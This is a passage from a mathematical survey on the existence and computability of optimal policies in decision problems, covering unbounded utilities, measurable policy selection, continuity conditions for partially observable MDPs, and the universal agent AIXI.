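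An agent could therefore keep an unbounded utility function if its prior made very good and very bad worlds improbable enough. If world N has utility N, probabilities proportional to 1/N³ give a finite expectation, while probabilities proportional to 1/N² do not. A prior based on simplicity doesn't shrink in this way, because a short program can describe an enormous number. The agent would have to doubt some simple hypotheses only because so much is at stake in them. Commenters on the post *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* discuss such a "leverage penalty". One reply is that although a single decision may be unlikely to affect a vast number of people, a universe could also contain vast numbers of people making ordinary decisions, and the stakes would be just as large.

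The post shows that the problem doesn't depend on computability or on calculating expectations. Suppose there are outcomes x₀, x₁, x₂, … such that, for every n, the agent prefers a coin flip between x₀ and xₙ₊₁ to getting xₙ for certain. Consider a lottery that gives x₀ with probability 1/2, x₁ with probability 1/4, x₂ with probability 1/8, and so on. Now replace each prize xₙ with the coin flip between x₀ and xₙ₊₁. Every part of the lottery has improved, but adding up the probabilities gives the original lottery. If improving every part improves the whole, the agent prefers the lottery to itself. Several commenters respond that the principle that improving every part improves the whole should hold only for mixtures of finitely many lotteries.

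The simplest response is to bound utility, which guarantees convergence. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* reports an argument by Robert Aumann that utility should be bounded anyway. If it were unbounded, then for any tiny probability there would be a prize so good that we should give up a long and happy life for that chance of winning it, even if losing meant a far worse outcome. Ord objects that bounding utility changes our choices even in finite cases. For example, if living N years has utility N/(N + 100), then 100 years for certain is worth 1/2, and a 40% chance of a longer life is never preferable, however long that life is.

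The last approach is to compare policies without calculating the expected utility of each. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) describes two options that each have a 45% chance of an infinitely good outcome and a 45% chance of an infinitely bad one. In the remaining 10% of cases, the first yields 10 and the second yields 11. Both expected utilities are undefined, but the second option is better by *stochastic dominance*, because it is at least as likely as the first to reach every threshold and more likely to reach some.

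Comparing policies by their differences in expected utility does not solve de Blanc's problem. The environments in the proof cancel, because they ignore the agent's actions and so contribute equally to every policy, but other environments do not. If two policies have different first actions, each of de Blanc's environments has a variant that delivers its enormous utility only after the first policy's action, and another that does so only after the second's. The sum of the differences in expected utility then has infinitely many terms of at least 1 and infinitely many of at most −1, so it doesn't converge either.

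## Infinitely many actions or observations

An agent with infinitely many actions can lack a best one even when it has no future to plan for, as in the earlier example of naming a whole number n for a reward of 1 − 1/n. Yet many models need continuous actions and observations, such as forces, prices and temperatures. In these models, the agent may have no best action in some situation, or it may have a best action in every situation but no policy with a well-defined value that always takes one.

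### Compact sets of actions

For a single choice, Weierstrass's theorem guarantees a best action if the set of actions is compact and the reward is upper semicontinuous. We can make the set of whole numbers compact by adding an action, "infinity", as their limit. In the number game, there is then a best action only if the reward for "infinity" is at least 1.

The same problem arises in an auction. Suppose a bidder values an object at 10 and knows that the only rival has bid 5. Any higher bid b wins and gains 10 − b, while a bid of 5 or less gains nothing. The bids from 0 to 10 form a compact set, but none is best: a bid of 5.01 gains 4.99, a bid of 5.001 gains 4.999, and a bid of 5 gains 0. If the bidder wins ties, a bid of 5 gains 5. The gain then jumps up at 5 instead of dropping, so it is upper semicontinuous, and bidding 5 is best. (Allowing only whole cents also produces a best bid,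 5.01, but that answer depends on the smallest coin.)

### Measurable policies

Suppose the agent observes a state before it acts. If there are countably many states, the value of a policy is a sum. Bertsekas (2012) points out in *Measure Theoretic Issues in Dynamic Programming* that this sum makes sense without any restriction on policies. If the states fill an interval, the value is an integral, and some policies are so irregular that the integral is undefined.

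Probability theory assigns probabilities only to certain sets, which form a *σ-algebra*. This is a collection that contains the whole space, the complement of each of its members, and the union of any finite or countably infinite list of its members. The *Borel sets* of the real line are the smallest σ-algebra that contains all intervals. A deterministic policy is *Borel measurable* if, for every Borel set of actions, the situations in which the policy takes an action from that set also form a Borel set. "Heat the room if it is below 18 degrees" is Borel measurable because the temperatures at which it heats form an interval.

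When there are countably many actions, we can build a good measurable policy by numbering them and, in each state, taking the first one whose value is within ε of the best. This method fails for uncountably many actions because they can't be numbered this way, and choosing a good action arbitrarily in each state may produce a policy that isn't measurable.

### Blackwell's example

David Blackwell gave an example of this difficulty in 1965, which Light (2023) restates in *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming*. States and actions are numbers from 0 to 1, and B is a Borel subset of the unit square. The agent observes a state s and chooses an action a. It receives a reward of 1 if (s, a) lies in B and 0 otherwise, and nothing happens afterwards.

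Let E be the set of states in which some action earns 1. E is the projection of B onto the state axis. The best achievable reward is 1 in E and 0 elsewhere, so every state has an optimal action. For any single action, the states in which it earns 1 form a Borel set, and E is the union of these sets over all actions. But there are uncountably many actions, and only countable unions of Borel sets are guaranteed to be Borel. Blackwell's example uses a B whose projection E is not Borel.

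Suppose some Borel measurable policy were within 0.5 of optimal in every state. Its expected reward would be at least 0.5 in every state in E and 0 in every other state. The expected reward of a Borel measurable policy is a Borel measurable function of the state, so the states in which it is positive form a Borel set. That set would be E, which is a contradiction. The argument covers random policies too, and it works for every ε below 1. **The example therefore rules out a Borel policy that is ε-optimal in every starting state at once.**

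In Blackwell's example, a good policy still exists for any one starting state. If the agent knows that it will start in s, it can always choose an action that is best in s. A good policy also exists for any given probability distribution p over starting states. Bertsekas and Shreve, in *Mathematical Issues in Dynamic Programming*, call a policy *p-ε-optimal* if it is ε-optimal in all starting states except a set of p-probability 0. They show that a p-ε-optimal Borel policy exists for every p and every ε > 0 in problems with finitely many steps and costs bounded on one side. If a best action exists at every step and in every state, as in Blackwell's example, some Borel policy is exactly optimal for p.

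The agent in Blackwell's example therefore has an optimal policy when policies are measured by their value from the start. But it has no policy that meets Leike's stricter definition, which requires the agent to act optimally after every history. The earlier proof obtained such a policy by switching to an optimal continuation whenever a history departed from the original plan. This requires choosing a continuation for every possible history, and with uncountably many observations these choices may not combine into a Borel policy.

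Shreve and Bertsekas (1978), in *Alternative Theoretical Frameworks for Finite Horizon Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimal Control*, object to ignoring failures of probability 0 because p is often unknown, or changes when the system runs repeatedly, so a new policy is needed each time. Planning backwards also becomes awkward, because the planner needs a suitable distribution over states at each later step before choosing the actions that lead there.

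The situation is worse if the available actions depend on the state, because there may then be no valid Borel policy to optimise over. *A Mixed Value and Policy Iteration Method for Stochastic Control* (Yu and Bertsekas, 2013) cites another result of Blackwell's, that even if the pairs of states and allowed actions form a Borel set, there may be no Borel policy that always takes an allowed action.

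### Allowing more policies

One fix is to allow policies that are not Borel measurable but still have a value under every probability distribution. A set is *universally measurable* if, for every distribution p, it is the union of a Borel set, which may depend on p, and a set of p-probability 0. A policy is universally measurable if, for every Borel set of actions, the states in which the policy takes an action from that set form a universally measurable set.

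Projections of Borel sets, known as *analytic* sets, are all universally measurable, so E qualifies. A smaller class, the *analytically measurable* policies, uses the σ-algebra generated by the analytic sets. The selection theorem that Bertsekas and Shreve present gives different guarantees for the three classes:

| Policies allowed | Action within ε of the best | Exactly best action, where one exists |
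| --- | --- | --- |
| Borel measurable | In almost every state, for a given p | In almost every state, for a given p |
| Analytically measurable | In every state | Not guaranteed |
| Universally measurable | In every state | In every such state |

In Blackwell's example, some universally measurable policy is therefore optimal in every state. Allowing such policies doesn't help when no best action exists, so the agent that must name a whole number still has only ε-optimal choices.

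The theorem extends to any number of steps because each step of planning keeps the reward function *upper semianalytic*, meaning that for every number c, the points where the function exceeds c form an analytic set. Taking the best action preserves this property, and so does averaging over the next state when the transition probabilities are Borel measurable.

With discounting, Light's proof is then almost the same as for a finite MDP. At every step, the agent takes an action whose value, including the value of the next state, is within (1 − γ)ε of the best. These losses have weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, which add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the total loss is at most ε. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the agent can lose up to 0.001 at each step. If every state has a best action, a stationary policy that always takes one is optimal.

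Allowing universally measurable policies, and not only Borel measurable ones, does not raise the best achievable value for any given starting state. Bertsekas and Shreve explain that, once the starting state is fixed, every universally measurable policy has a Borel measurable equivalent with the same value. The larger class matters only for claims about all starting states at once.

This repair breaks *policy iteration*, a standard algorithm that computes the value of a policy, improves the policy in every state, and repeats. The value of a universally measurable policy need not be upper semianalytic, so the selection theorem may not apply at the improvement step. Yu and Bertsekas avoid this by replacing policy evaluation with a stopping problem, in which the agent either continues with the policy or stops and receives an estimate of the optimal value. Their method then updates the estimate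 and repeats.

Adding an opponent can also require stronger set-theoretic assumptions. *On Strategic Measures and Optimality Properties in Discrete-Time Stochastic Control* (Yu, 2022) studies an agent that minimises its worst-case cost without seeing the opponent's actions. The standard axioms of set theory cannot settle some of the measurability questions that arise, so Yu assumes an additional axiom, analytic determinacy.

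A more radical alternative is to drop the requirement that probabilities add up over infinite lists of events. Every set can then have a probability, and every policy has a value if rewards are bounded. Sudderth shows in *Some Finitely Additive Dynamic Programming* that the proof for countable state spaces then works unchanged for any sets of states and actions. In discounted problems, non-measurable policies do no better than measurable ones. However, there are usually many ways to extend the original probabilities to all sets. Without discounting, the limit of expected values can also differ from the expected value of the limit, so good stationary policies may not exist.

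### Assuming continuity

The other fix keeps Borel policies and restricts the problem. If the set B in Blackwell's example were closed, its projection would be closed, and therefore Borel, because the square is compact. The reward, which is 1 on B and 0 elsewhere, would also be upper semicontinuous.

Light gives general conditions for discounted problems. Each state has a compact set of allowed actions, and limits of allowed actions are allowed. Rewards are bounded and upper semicontinuous in the state and action together. Transitions are *weakly continuous*, meaning that the expected value of any bounded continuous function of the next state varies continuously with the current state and action. **Under these conditions, some stationary Borel policy is optimal in every state.** Taking the best action and averaging over the next state both preserve upper semicontinuity, so the optimal value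 is upper semicontinuous. A measurable selection theorem then gives a Borel policy that always takes a best action.

*On Continuous Dynamic Programming* also uses a selection theorem in its existence proof. In the paper's model, every earlier transition contributes a factor to the weight on a reward, so the weight can depend on the whole history.

These theorems also need a reasonably regular state space. In *Nonexistence of measurable optimal selections*, Burgess and Maitra (1992) construct a compact, upper semicontinuous one-step problem in which every state has an optimal action, but no Borel policy always takes one. Their state space is a separable metric space, a wider class than the Borel subsets of complete separable metric spaces that most of the theory assumes.

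The continuity of transitions matters even if every reward is continuous. Suppose an agent can push a ball with any force a from 0 to 1, which reduces its reward by a. Any positive force sends the ball to a goal worth 1, but without a push the ball stays where it is. A force of 0.01 yields 0.99 and a force of 0.001 yields 0.999, but no value of a yields 1. The transition changes abruptly at a = 0, so it is not weakly continuous.

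*Setwise* continuity, also called strong continuity, is a stronger condition that extends the requirement to all bounded Borel functions of the next state. If the next state equals the action, transitions are weakly but not setwise continuous, because the probability that the next state is 0 jumps from 0 to 1 when the action reaches 0. Adding noise with a smooth density makes the transitions setwise continuous.

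In return, setwise continuity allows rewards to be less regular. Suppose the action is a number from 0 to 1, the next state s equals the action, and the reward is 1 − s if s > 0 and 0 if s = 0. There is no best action, because smaller positive actions give higher rewards but action 0 gives none. If noise drawn uniformly from 0 to 0.1 is added to the state, the state is 0 with probability 0, so the drop in reward there has no effect. Action 0 is then best, with an expected reward of 0.95. In general, weak continuity requires rewards to be upper semicontinuous in the state and action together, while under setwise continuity they need only be upper semicontinuous in the action for each state and Borel measurable overall.

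Bertsekas considers continuity assumptions less widely applicable than universal measurability because they may be restrictive or hard to check. However, compactness and continuity guarantee that an exactly optimal policy exists, while universal measurability guarantees only nearly optimal policies, but under weak assumptions.

### Actions without bounds

Many models let the agent choose any real number, and the set of real numbers is not compact. An optimal action can still exist if extreme actions carry large penalties. Suppose action a carries a penalty of (a − 3)². Any action outside the range from −7 to 13 carries a penalty of more than 100, so the agent can ignore it. The remaining actions form a compact set.

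A cost function is *inf-compact* if, for every finite number λ, the points with cost at most λ form a compact set. For example, suppose an agent names a positive whole number n at cost 1/n. This cost function is not inf-compact, because the actions that cost at most 0.5 are 2, 3, 4 and so on, and an infinite set of whole numbers is not compact.

A problem with several steps may have no optimal policy even if every state has an action that minimizes the immediate penalty. Suppose the agent first chooses a number x from 0 to 1, with penalty x, and then any number a, with penalty |xa − 1|. If x is positive, choosing a = 1/x makes the second penalty 0. If x is 0, the second penalty is 1 whatever the agent chooses. The total can therefore be as close to 0 as the agent likes but never 0, so the first step has no best action, although the second always does. As x approaches 0, the best second action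 grows without bound.

Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zgurovsky (2014), in *Partially Observable Total-Cost Markov Decision Processes with Weakly Continuous Transition Probabilities*, exclude this with a condition called *K-inf-compactness*. It requires the cost function to be inf-compact whenever the states are restricted to a compact set. For costs bounded below, this means that the cost is lower semicontinuous and that, if a sequence of states converges and the costs stay bounded above, the corresponding actions have a limit point. The example violates this condition because the actions 1/x have no limit point.

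K-inf-compactness and weakly continuous transitions together guarantee a stationary optimal policy when costs are discounted and bounded below, or undiscounted and never negative. Feinberg and colleagues consider K-inf-compactness a mild condition and note that cost functions in operations research usually satisfy it. The quadratic costs common in control engineering also satisfy it if they penalise large actions.

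### Hidden states

An agent often cannot see the state and receives only an observation that depends on it, which makes the problem a *partially observable* MDP. The standard approach is to treat the agent's *belief*, its probability distribution over the hidden state given everything observed so far, as the state of a new, fully observed MDP. The existence theorems above apply to this new MDP if beliefs change in a weakly continuous way.

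An optimal policy may not exist even if everything in the problem is continuous. Suppose the hidden state θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent sets the power of a sensor to any number a from 0 to 1, which subtracts a from its reward, and the sensor reading is exactly aθ. The agent then guesses θ and receives 1 if the guess is right. At any power a > 0, the reading reveals θ, so the agent can always guess correctly and earn 1 − a. At power 0, the reading is always 0, and guessing earns 0.5 on average. The supremum is therefore 1, and no policy attains it.

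The actions form a compact set, the costs are continuous, and the distribution of readings is weakly continuous in a. However, the agent's updated belief is discontinuous at power 0. At any positive power, the agent's probability that θ = 1 moves from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, while at power 0 it stays at 0.5.

Feinberg and colleagues prove that such jumps cannot occur if transitions are weakly continuous and observation probabilities are continuous in *total variation*. The second condition means that when states and actions converge, the expected values of all Borel functions of the observation with values between −1 and 1 converge at a common rate. **If the underlying costs are also K-inf-compact, an optimal policy exists.** The sensor violates the second condition because, at any positive power, a function can equal 1 at the reading a and −1 at the reading 0.

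Random noise in the reading, however small, restores an optimum. If the noise is normal with standard deviation 0.01, the best power is about 0.049, and the agent earns about 0.94. With less noise, the best power is lower and the agent earns more.

A counterexample by Feinberg and colleagues shows that setwise continuity of the observations is not enough. But if the possible observations form a countable discrete set, weak continuity is enough, because it is then equivalent to continuity in total variation. For example, if the display of the sensor above randomly rounded readings to a few values, with probabilities that varied continuously with the exact reading, the jump could not occur.

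Onésimo Hernández-Lerma's older condition requires the updated belief to be a continuous function of the old belief, the action and the observation. This is stricter than necessary. Suppose that, for an action a, an alarm sounds with probability a if a > 0 and θ = 1, with probability −a if a < 0 and θ = 0, and never otherwise. After an alarm, the agent is certain that θ = 1 if a was positive and that θ = 0 if a was negative, so the updated belief jumps at a = 0. But the probability of an alarm approaches 0 as a does, so the probability distribution over updated beliefs still changes continuously. Feinberg and colleagues found an example of this kind, which led them to look for a weaker condition.

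Sensors with sharp thresholds remain a difficult case. Díaz-Infante Velasco, García Gómez and Minjárez-Sosa (2026), in *Recursive Filtering and Stochastic Control under Finite Partition-Based Observations*, study agents that learn only which of finitely many regions contains the hidden state. For example, a thermometer may report only whether the temperature is above 100 degrees. The probability of the report "above" jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so observations are not continuous in total variation, even though there are only two possible reports. Díaz-Infante Velasco and colleagues combine the reported region with a belief restricted to it, and give conditions under which a stationary policy is optimal for discounted costs. They also bound the error in the value when the agent uses an approximate belief.

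Noise in the hidden state can also help. If the state's transition probabilities are continuous in total variation and the sensor does not depend on the action, the joint distribution of the next state and the observation is also continuous in total variation, however abruptly the sensor's readings change with the state. Beliefs then change in a weakly continuous way.

Leike suggests that compact sets of actions and percepts might replace finite ones. If we treat the whole history as the state, Light's conditions guarantee an optimal policy when the set of actions is compact, rewards are bounded and continuous, and the probabilities of percepts are weakly continuous in the history and action. The sensor example shows that compactness alone is not enough. After a reading of 0, a guess of 0 is certain to be right if the power was positive, but has only a 0.5 probability of being right if the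 power was 0.

### Distributions over whole histories

Another approach uses probability distributions over infinite histories instead of beliefs. In a given environment, each policy produces one such distribution, called a *strategic measure*. We can then study weak convergence of these distributions rather than convergence of policies. If the set of achievable distributions is compact and expected utility is upper semicontinuous on it, Weierstrass's theorem gives an optimal policy. The utility can be any suitable function of the whole history. Yu notes that Schäl and Balder have studied the topology of strategic measures, as have Yüksel and Saldi for teams of decision-makers.

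This approach needs random policies. Suppose the agent observes a number s, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the nth policy in a sequence chooses the nth binary digit of s as its action. As n grows, the joint distribution of s and the action converges to one in which the action is a fair coin flip, independent of s. Only a random policy produces that distribution.

In a fully observed MDP, the only requirement for a distribution to be achievable is that each next state follows the transition probabilities. If transitions are weakly continuous, limits of achievable distributions also meet this requirement. So if the sets of states and actions are compact, the set of achievable distributions is compact for a fixed starting distribution.

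When states are hidden, the agent's actions must depend only on what it has observed, and a limiting distribution can violate this requirement. In the sensor example, let the power shrink to 0 while the agent keeps guessing correctly. In the limiting distribution, the power is 0, the reading is always 0, and the guess is still always right. No policy can achieve this, because the agent would have to know θ without any information about it. A continuity condition on observations is therefore still needed when looking at whole histories.

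Nearly optimal policies exist under much weaker assumptions. Yu proves that the set of strategic measures is analytic, without assuming compactness or continuity, and derives universally measurable policies that are ε-optimal from every starting state. The result covers hidden states, several kinds of long-run average cost, and measures of risk that depend on more than the expected cost at each step.

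For some problems, a simpler summary than the distribution over histories is enough. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies*, use the expected time that the agent spends in each set of state-action pairs. They consider processes that eventually stop, where the expected time remaining after step t tends to 0 at a common rate for all policies, much as in Lattimore and Hutter's Assumption 9. For a fixed starting distribution and d bounded reward functions, every policy has the same expected total rewards as some stationary policy that randomises among at most d + 1 actions in each state. If no single state ever has positive probability, that stationary policy can be deterministic. So if such a process has an optimal policy, one of these simpler policies is also optimal.

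## AIXI and other universal agents

AIXI is a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a formal model of general intelligence. It considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate, gives simpler environments more weight, and maximises its expected reward. AIXI is therefore well defined only if an optimal policy exists. One exists under the usual assumptions, but no program can compute it, and AIXI may never learn to act well in its actual environment.

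### An optimal policy for a universal mixture

AIXI's hypotheses are the lower semicomputable environments. For each of these, some program can approximate every probability from below, with estimates that converge to the true value. There are only countably many programs, so we can list these environments and combine them in a Bayesian mixture ξ. The usual weight of an environment ν is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so simpler environments get more weight. AIXI is a policy that maximises expected discounted reward in ξ.

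In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter assume finitely many actions and percepts, rewards between 0 and 1, and summable discount weights. These are the conditions of the existence theorem for discounted reward. The probabilities in the mixture ξ may add up to less than 1, but we can assign the missing probability to an extra percept, "ended", which then repeats forever with reward 0. The mixture is then an ordinary environment, so it has an optimal policy.

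AIXI may have more than one optimal policy. If two actions tie for the highest value after some history, an optimal policy can take either. With summable discounting, any rule for breaking these ties gives an optimal policy. AIXI also depends on the choice of programming language, which affects the lengths of the shortest programs, and therefore the weights on environments and possibly the optimal actions.

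### Missing probability as death

Some of AIXI's hypotheses are only *semimeasures*, which means that the probabilities of a history's continuations can add up to less than the probability of the history itself. For example, a program that uses random bits to choose its next output might print 1 with probability 1/2, print 0 with probability 1/4, and otherwise run forever without printing anything, so the probabilities of its next output add up to only 3/4. Wyeth and Hutter point out that no algorithm can determine which programs have this defect, so AIXI can't leave them out.

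The traditional interpretation is that the missing probability is the chance that the interaction ends, or that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter illustrate this with a "perilous" environment. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2 with probability 1/2, and otherwise the environment produces no percept and the interaction ends. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

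The safe policy of always taking action 1 has value 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always takes action 2 receives its reward at step t with probability 2^(−t), so its value is lower, at 2(1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

If histories can end, a general utility function must assign a number to finite histories as well as infinite ones. Wyeth and Hutter therefore extend their continuity condition to include continuations in which the interaction ends. The highest and lowest utilities possible after n steps must still converge to the utility of the infinite history.

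Discounted reward up to the time of death meets this condition. A fixed penalty of 10 for dying at any time does not, because the agent could still incur the whole penalty after any number of steps.

Wyeth and Hutter only sketch the proof that their condition guarantees an optimal policy, but the details are easy to fill in. If we extend each finite history by repeating the percept "ended" forever, the finite and infinite histories together form a compact space. The existence argument for continuous utilities on infinite histories then applies unchanged.

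The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With the fixed penalty for dying, utility can jump up at a limit but never drop, so an optimal policy still exists. If the agent instead received 1 − 1/n for dying at step n and 0 for living forever, no policy would be optimal, as in the button problem.

### Missing probability as ignorance

In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a note on the paper, Wyeth writes that the death interpretation isn't sufficiently justified. A program that stops printing may have failed to predict what comes next without predicting that anything will end. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the missing probability as ignorance, meaning that the interaction continues but the hypothesis doesn't specify how.

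An ordinary expectation needs a complete probability distribution, so they use the *Choquet integral* instead. For a non-negative utility u it is

∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, with b running from 0 to infinity

Here ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that the hypothesis guarantees to histories with utility at least b. Probability missing after a history h counts towards ν(u ≥ b) only if *every* infinite continuation of h has utility at least b.

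For example, suppose a hypothesis assigns probability 0.5 to utility 1 and 0.3 to utility 0.4, leaving 0.2 missing, and that no history has utility below 0.4. Then ν(u ≥ b) is 1 for b up to 0.4 and 0.5 for b between 0.4 and 1, so the Choquet integral is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Assigning the missing 0.2 to the worst possible utility gives the same number, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, in general, the Choquet integral equals an ordinary expectation in which each broken-off history has the lowest utility of any of its continuations.

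If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation is one with no further reward. The agent then keeps the discounted reward it has already received, exactly as if it had died. **For discounted reward with a finite set of non-negative rewards that includes 0, the Choquet integral therefore equals the standard value function.**

In the perilous environment, the only rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation still gives 1 at every step. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, more than always taking action 1. The table shows how the values change if 0 is also a possible reward, and if we subtract 2 from both rewards.

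| Possible rewards | Always action 1 | Always action 2 (death) | Always action 2 (ignorance) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| 0, 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| −1 and 0 | −1 | 0 | −2/3 |

The last row shows the effect of negative rewards. (For negative utilities, the Choquet integral has a second term, the integral of ν(u ≥ b) − 1 over negative b.) If death is worth 0 and living is worth less, an agent does better by dying. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work by Martin, Everitt and Hutter on such suicidal behaviour. If the missing probability instead represents ignorance, stopping doesn't help the agent, because the worst continuation gives −1 forever.

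Adding a constant to every reward does not change which policies are optimal in an environment whose probabilities add up to 1. This fails for semimeasures under the death interpretation, where subtracting 2 from the rewards 1 and 2 reverses the ranking of the two policies. Under the ignorance interpretation, the same subtraction lowers both policies' values by 2, so their ranking stays the same.

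An optimal policy exists under the ignorance interpretation too. If a utility function on infinite histories is continuous, it remains continuous when we give each finite history the lowest utility of its continuations. However, as Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge, ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. One alternative is to rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. For the program that prints 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 with probability 1/4, they would become 2/3 and 1/3.

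### A policy that exists but that no program computes

The existence theorem doesn't show that a program could compute an optimal policy. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not computable, whichever universal machine determines the prior.

Suppose a program did compute AIXI's policy. A second program could then simulate that policy, giving the agent reward 0 for as long as it follows the policy and reward 1 at every step from its first deviation onwards. This second program is a computable environment, so it has some positive weight w in the mixture. While the agent follows the policy in this environment, it learns to predict its own rewards, and the value it expects tends to 0. Deviating would be worth at least w, since the environment remains consistent with everything the agent has seen. Deviating would therefore eventually have a higher expected value than following the policy, which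 contradicts the assumption that the policy is optimal in the mixture.

A weaker requirement is *limit computability*. A program may revise its answer for each history finitely many times, and it need not indicate when the answer is final. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should at least be limit computable, because otherwise no ordinary program can approximate it and it can't guide practical research.

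Hutter's original infinite-horizon definition of AIXI does not always meet the requirement. It counts rewards only in histories that never end. Suppose action α gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while action β gives 0.01 and the environment continues with no further reward. The agent chooses β, because the reward for α comes in a history that ends. To evaluate a policy, a program would have to determine which histories continue forever, and no finite computation can do this. Leike and Hutter show that, for some universal machines, even an ε-optimal policy under this definition is not limit computable.

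(An optimal policy still exists under the original definition if rewards are non-negative. Surviving forever is a "never" goal, so value can jump up at a limit of policies but not drop.)

The standard value function avoids this problem because it weights each reward by the probability that the agent receives it, so adding more steps can only increase the total. With this value function, Leike and Hutter prove that an ε-optimal version of AIXI is limit computable for every universal machine. They also prove that exactly optimal AIXI is incomputable and give an upper bound one level above limit computability, which leaves open whether it is limit computable.

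The difference comes from ties. A program can only estimate the values of two actions, without a bound on the error of its current estimates. Suppose its successive estimates of the difference in value are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. The true difference is 0, so either action is optimal. But a program that always picks the action with the higher current estimate switches every time and never settles on one. It can't apply a fixed tie-breaking rule without first establishing that the two values are equal.

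An agent that tolerates a small loss can avoid this by switching only if the other action looks better by more than, say, 0.001. In the example, it never switches after the first thousand estimates. In general, estimates that converge can trigger only finitely many switches. The losses from successive actions add up, so the tolerance must be smaller than ε.

For a known environment whose probabilities add up to 1, finding an ε-optimal or exactly optimal policy is one level easier. The values can be computed to any accuracy, so an ε-optimal policy is computable. An exactly optimal policy is limit computable, because a program can assume that two actions are tied until it finds a difference between their values, and then change its answer.

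### Optimal in the mixture, but not in the true environment

AIXI's policy is optimal on average over its hypotheses, but it may do badly in a particular environment. An agent that doesn't know its environment will make mistakes at first, so it is reasonable to require only that it eventually act optimally. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) asked whether a single policy can do this in every deterministic computable environment.

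Asymptotic optimality depends on the agent's shortfall at each step, the difference between the best value still achievable and the value of its policy. A policy is *strongly* asymptotically optimal if this shortfall tends to 0 in every environment in the class. It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average shortfall over all steps so far tends to 0 there. The weak version allows infinitely many serious mistakes if they become rare enough. Both versions ignore opportunities the agent has already destroyed. An agent that falls into an inescapable trap counts as optimal from then on, because nothing better remains possible.

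Lattimore and Hutter prove three negative results:

- If the discount function is computable, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal.
- No computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal.
- With the discount weights 1/(t(t + 1)), no policy at all is weakly asymptotically optimal, computable or not.

The first proof relies on the need to keep exploring. Suppose the action "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0, with a discount factor of 0.9. Playing "down" three times in a row loses 27% of the achievable value, so a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must stop doing so after some time T. Now consider an environment that is identical except that, after time T, playing "down" three times in a row makes every later "down" give a reward of 1. The agent never discovers this. It gets a value of at most 1/2, while always playing "down" would give about 0.73.

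The second result uses an adversary that pays 1 whenever the agent's action differs from the one its program would choose.

In the third result, the agent's horizon grows with its age. With the weights 1/(t(t + 1)), the total weight from step t onwards is 1/t, and half of it lies beyond step 2t. The agent may have to repeat an unpromising action from step t to step 2t to find out whether a long run of it pays off. By step 2t, this experiment has taken up half of the agent's steps. If the agent runs such experiments infinitely often, its average shortfall does not tend to 0, but if it stops, it can miss a reward that another run would unlock.

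For geometric discounting, where the horizon stays fixed, Lattimore and Hutter construct a policy that is weakly asymptotically optimal with probability 1. The agent keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and normally acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At each step t, it has a 1/t probability of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log t steps. With natural logarithms, it explores for about a hundred of its first million steps on average, so the loss from exploration vanishes.

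The agent changes its model only finitely many times, because the true environment is on the list and always fits the observations. Suppose the final model led to bad actions too often. Then infinitely many bursts of random actions would start at times when following the optimal policy for the true environment would expose the model's error. With probability 1, the actions in some burst would match that policy for long enough to expose the error, and the agent would replace the model, contradicting the assumption that it was final.

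We can infer little from the guarantee about performance in any realistic time. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.01, the relevant horizon is 44 steps, and bursts reach that length only after about 10¹⁹ steps. The policy is also incomputable, since no program can always find the first environment on the list that fits.

AIXI has no such built-in exploration. Hutter had conjectured that it was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments, but Laurent Orseau proved that it is not, because in some environments it eventually stops exploring. It is still optimal in the mixture, because not experimenting is the right choice under its prior when an experiment is expected to lose more reward than it gains.

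### Environments that contain similar agents

AIXI's hypotheses include every computable environment, but AIXI itself is not computable, so they may not include an environment that contains another AIXI agent. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a class of policies such that, when an agent is uncertain which policies in the class the other agents follow, its best response is also in the class.

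Small classes with this property are easy to find. One example, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the set of policies that cooperate until a fixed time or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. An agent that expects the other player to follow one of these policies has a best response in the same set. But *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* points out that the set no longer has the property if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last action.

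In that paper, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein use a *reflective oracle* to obtain a large class. An oracle is a device that programs can consult, and this one answers questions of the form "Does program T output 1 on input x with probability greater than p?" T may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less, but it may answer at random if the two are equal.

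This freedom to answer randomly prevents paradoxes. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle says yes with probability 1/2, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and a random answer is allowed in that case.

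A fixed-point argument shows that a single oracle can answer all such questions consistently. An oracle assigns each of countably many questions a probability from 0 to 1 of answering yes, so the set of all oracles is compact. Each oracle determines how the programs behave, and their behaviour determines which answers are correct. A fixed point is an oracle whose answers are correct for the behaviour it produces. The fixed-point theorem requires that the set of correct answers for each oracle be convex, and that limits of correct answers be correct for the limiting oracle. Both conditions hold because any probability from 0 to 1 is allowed at exact equality.

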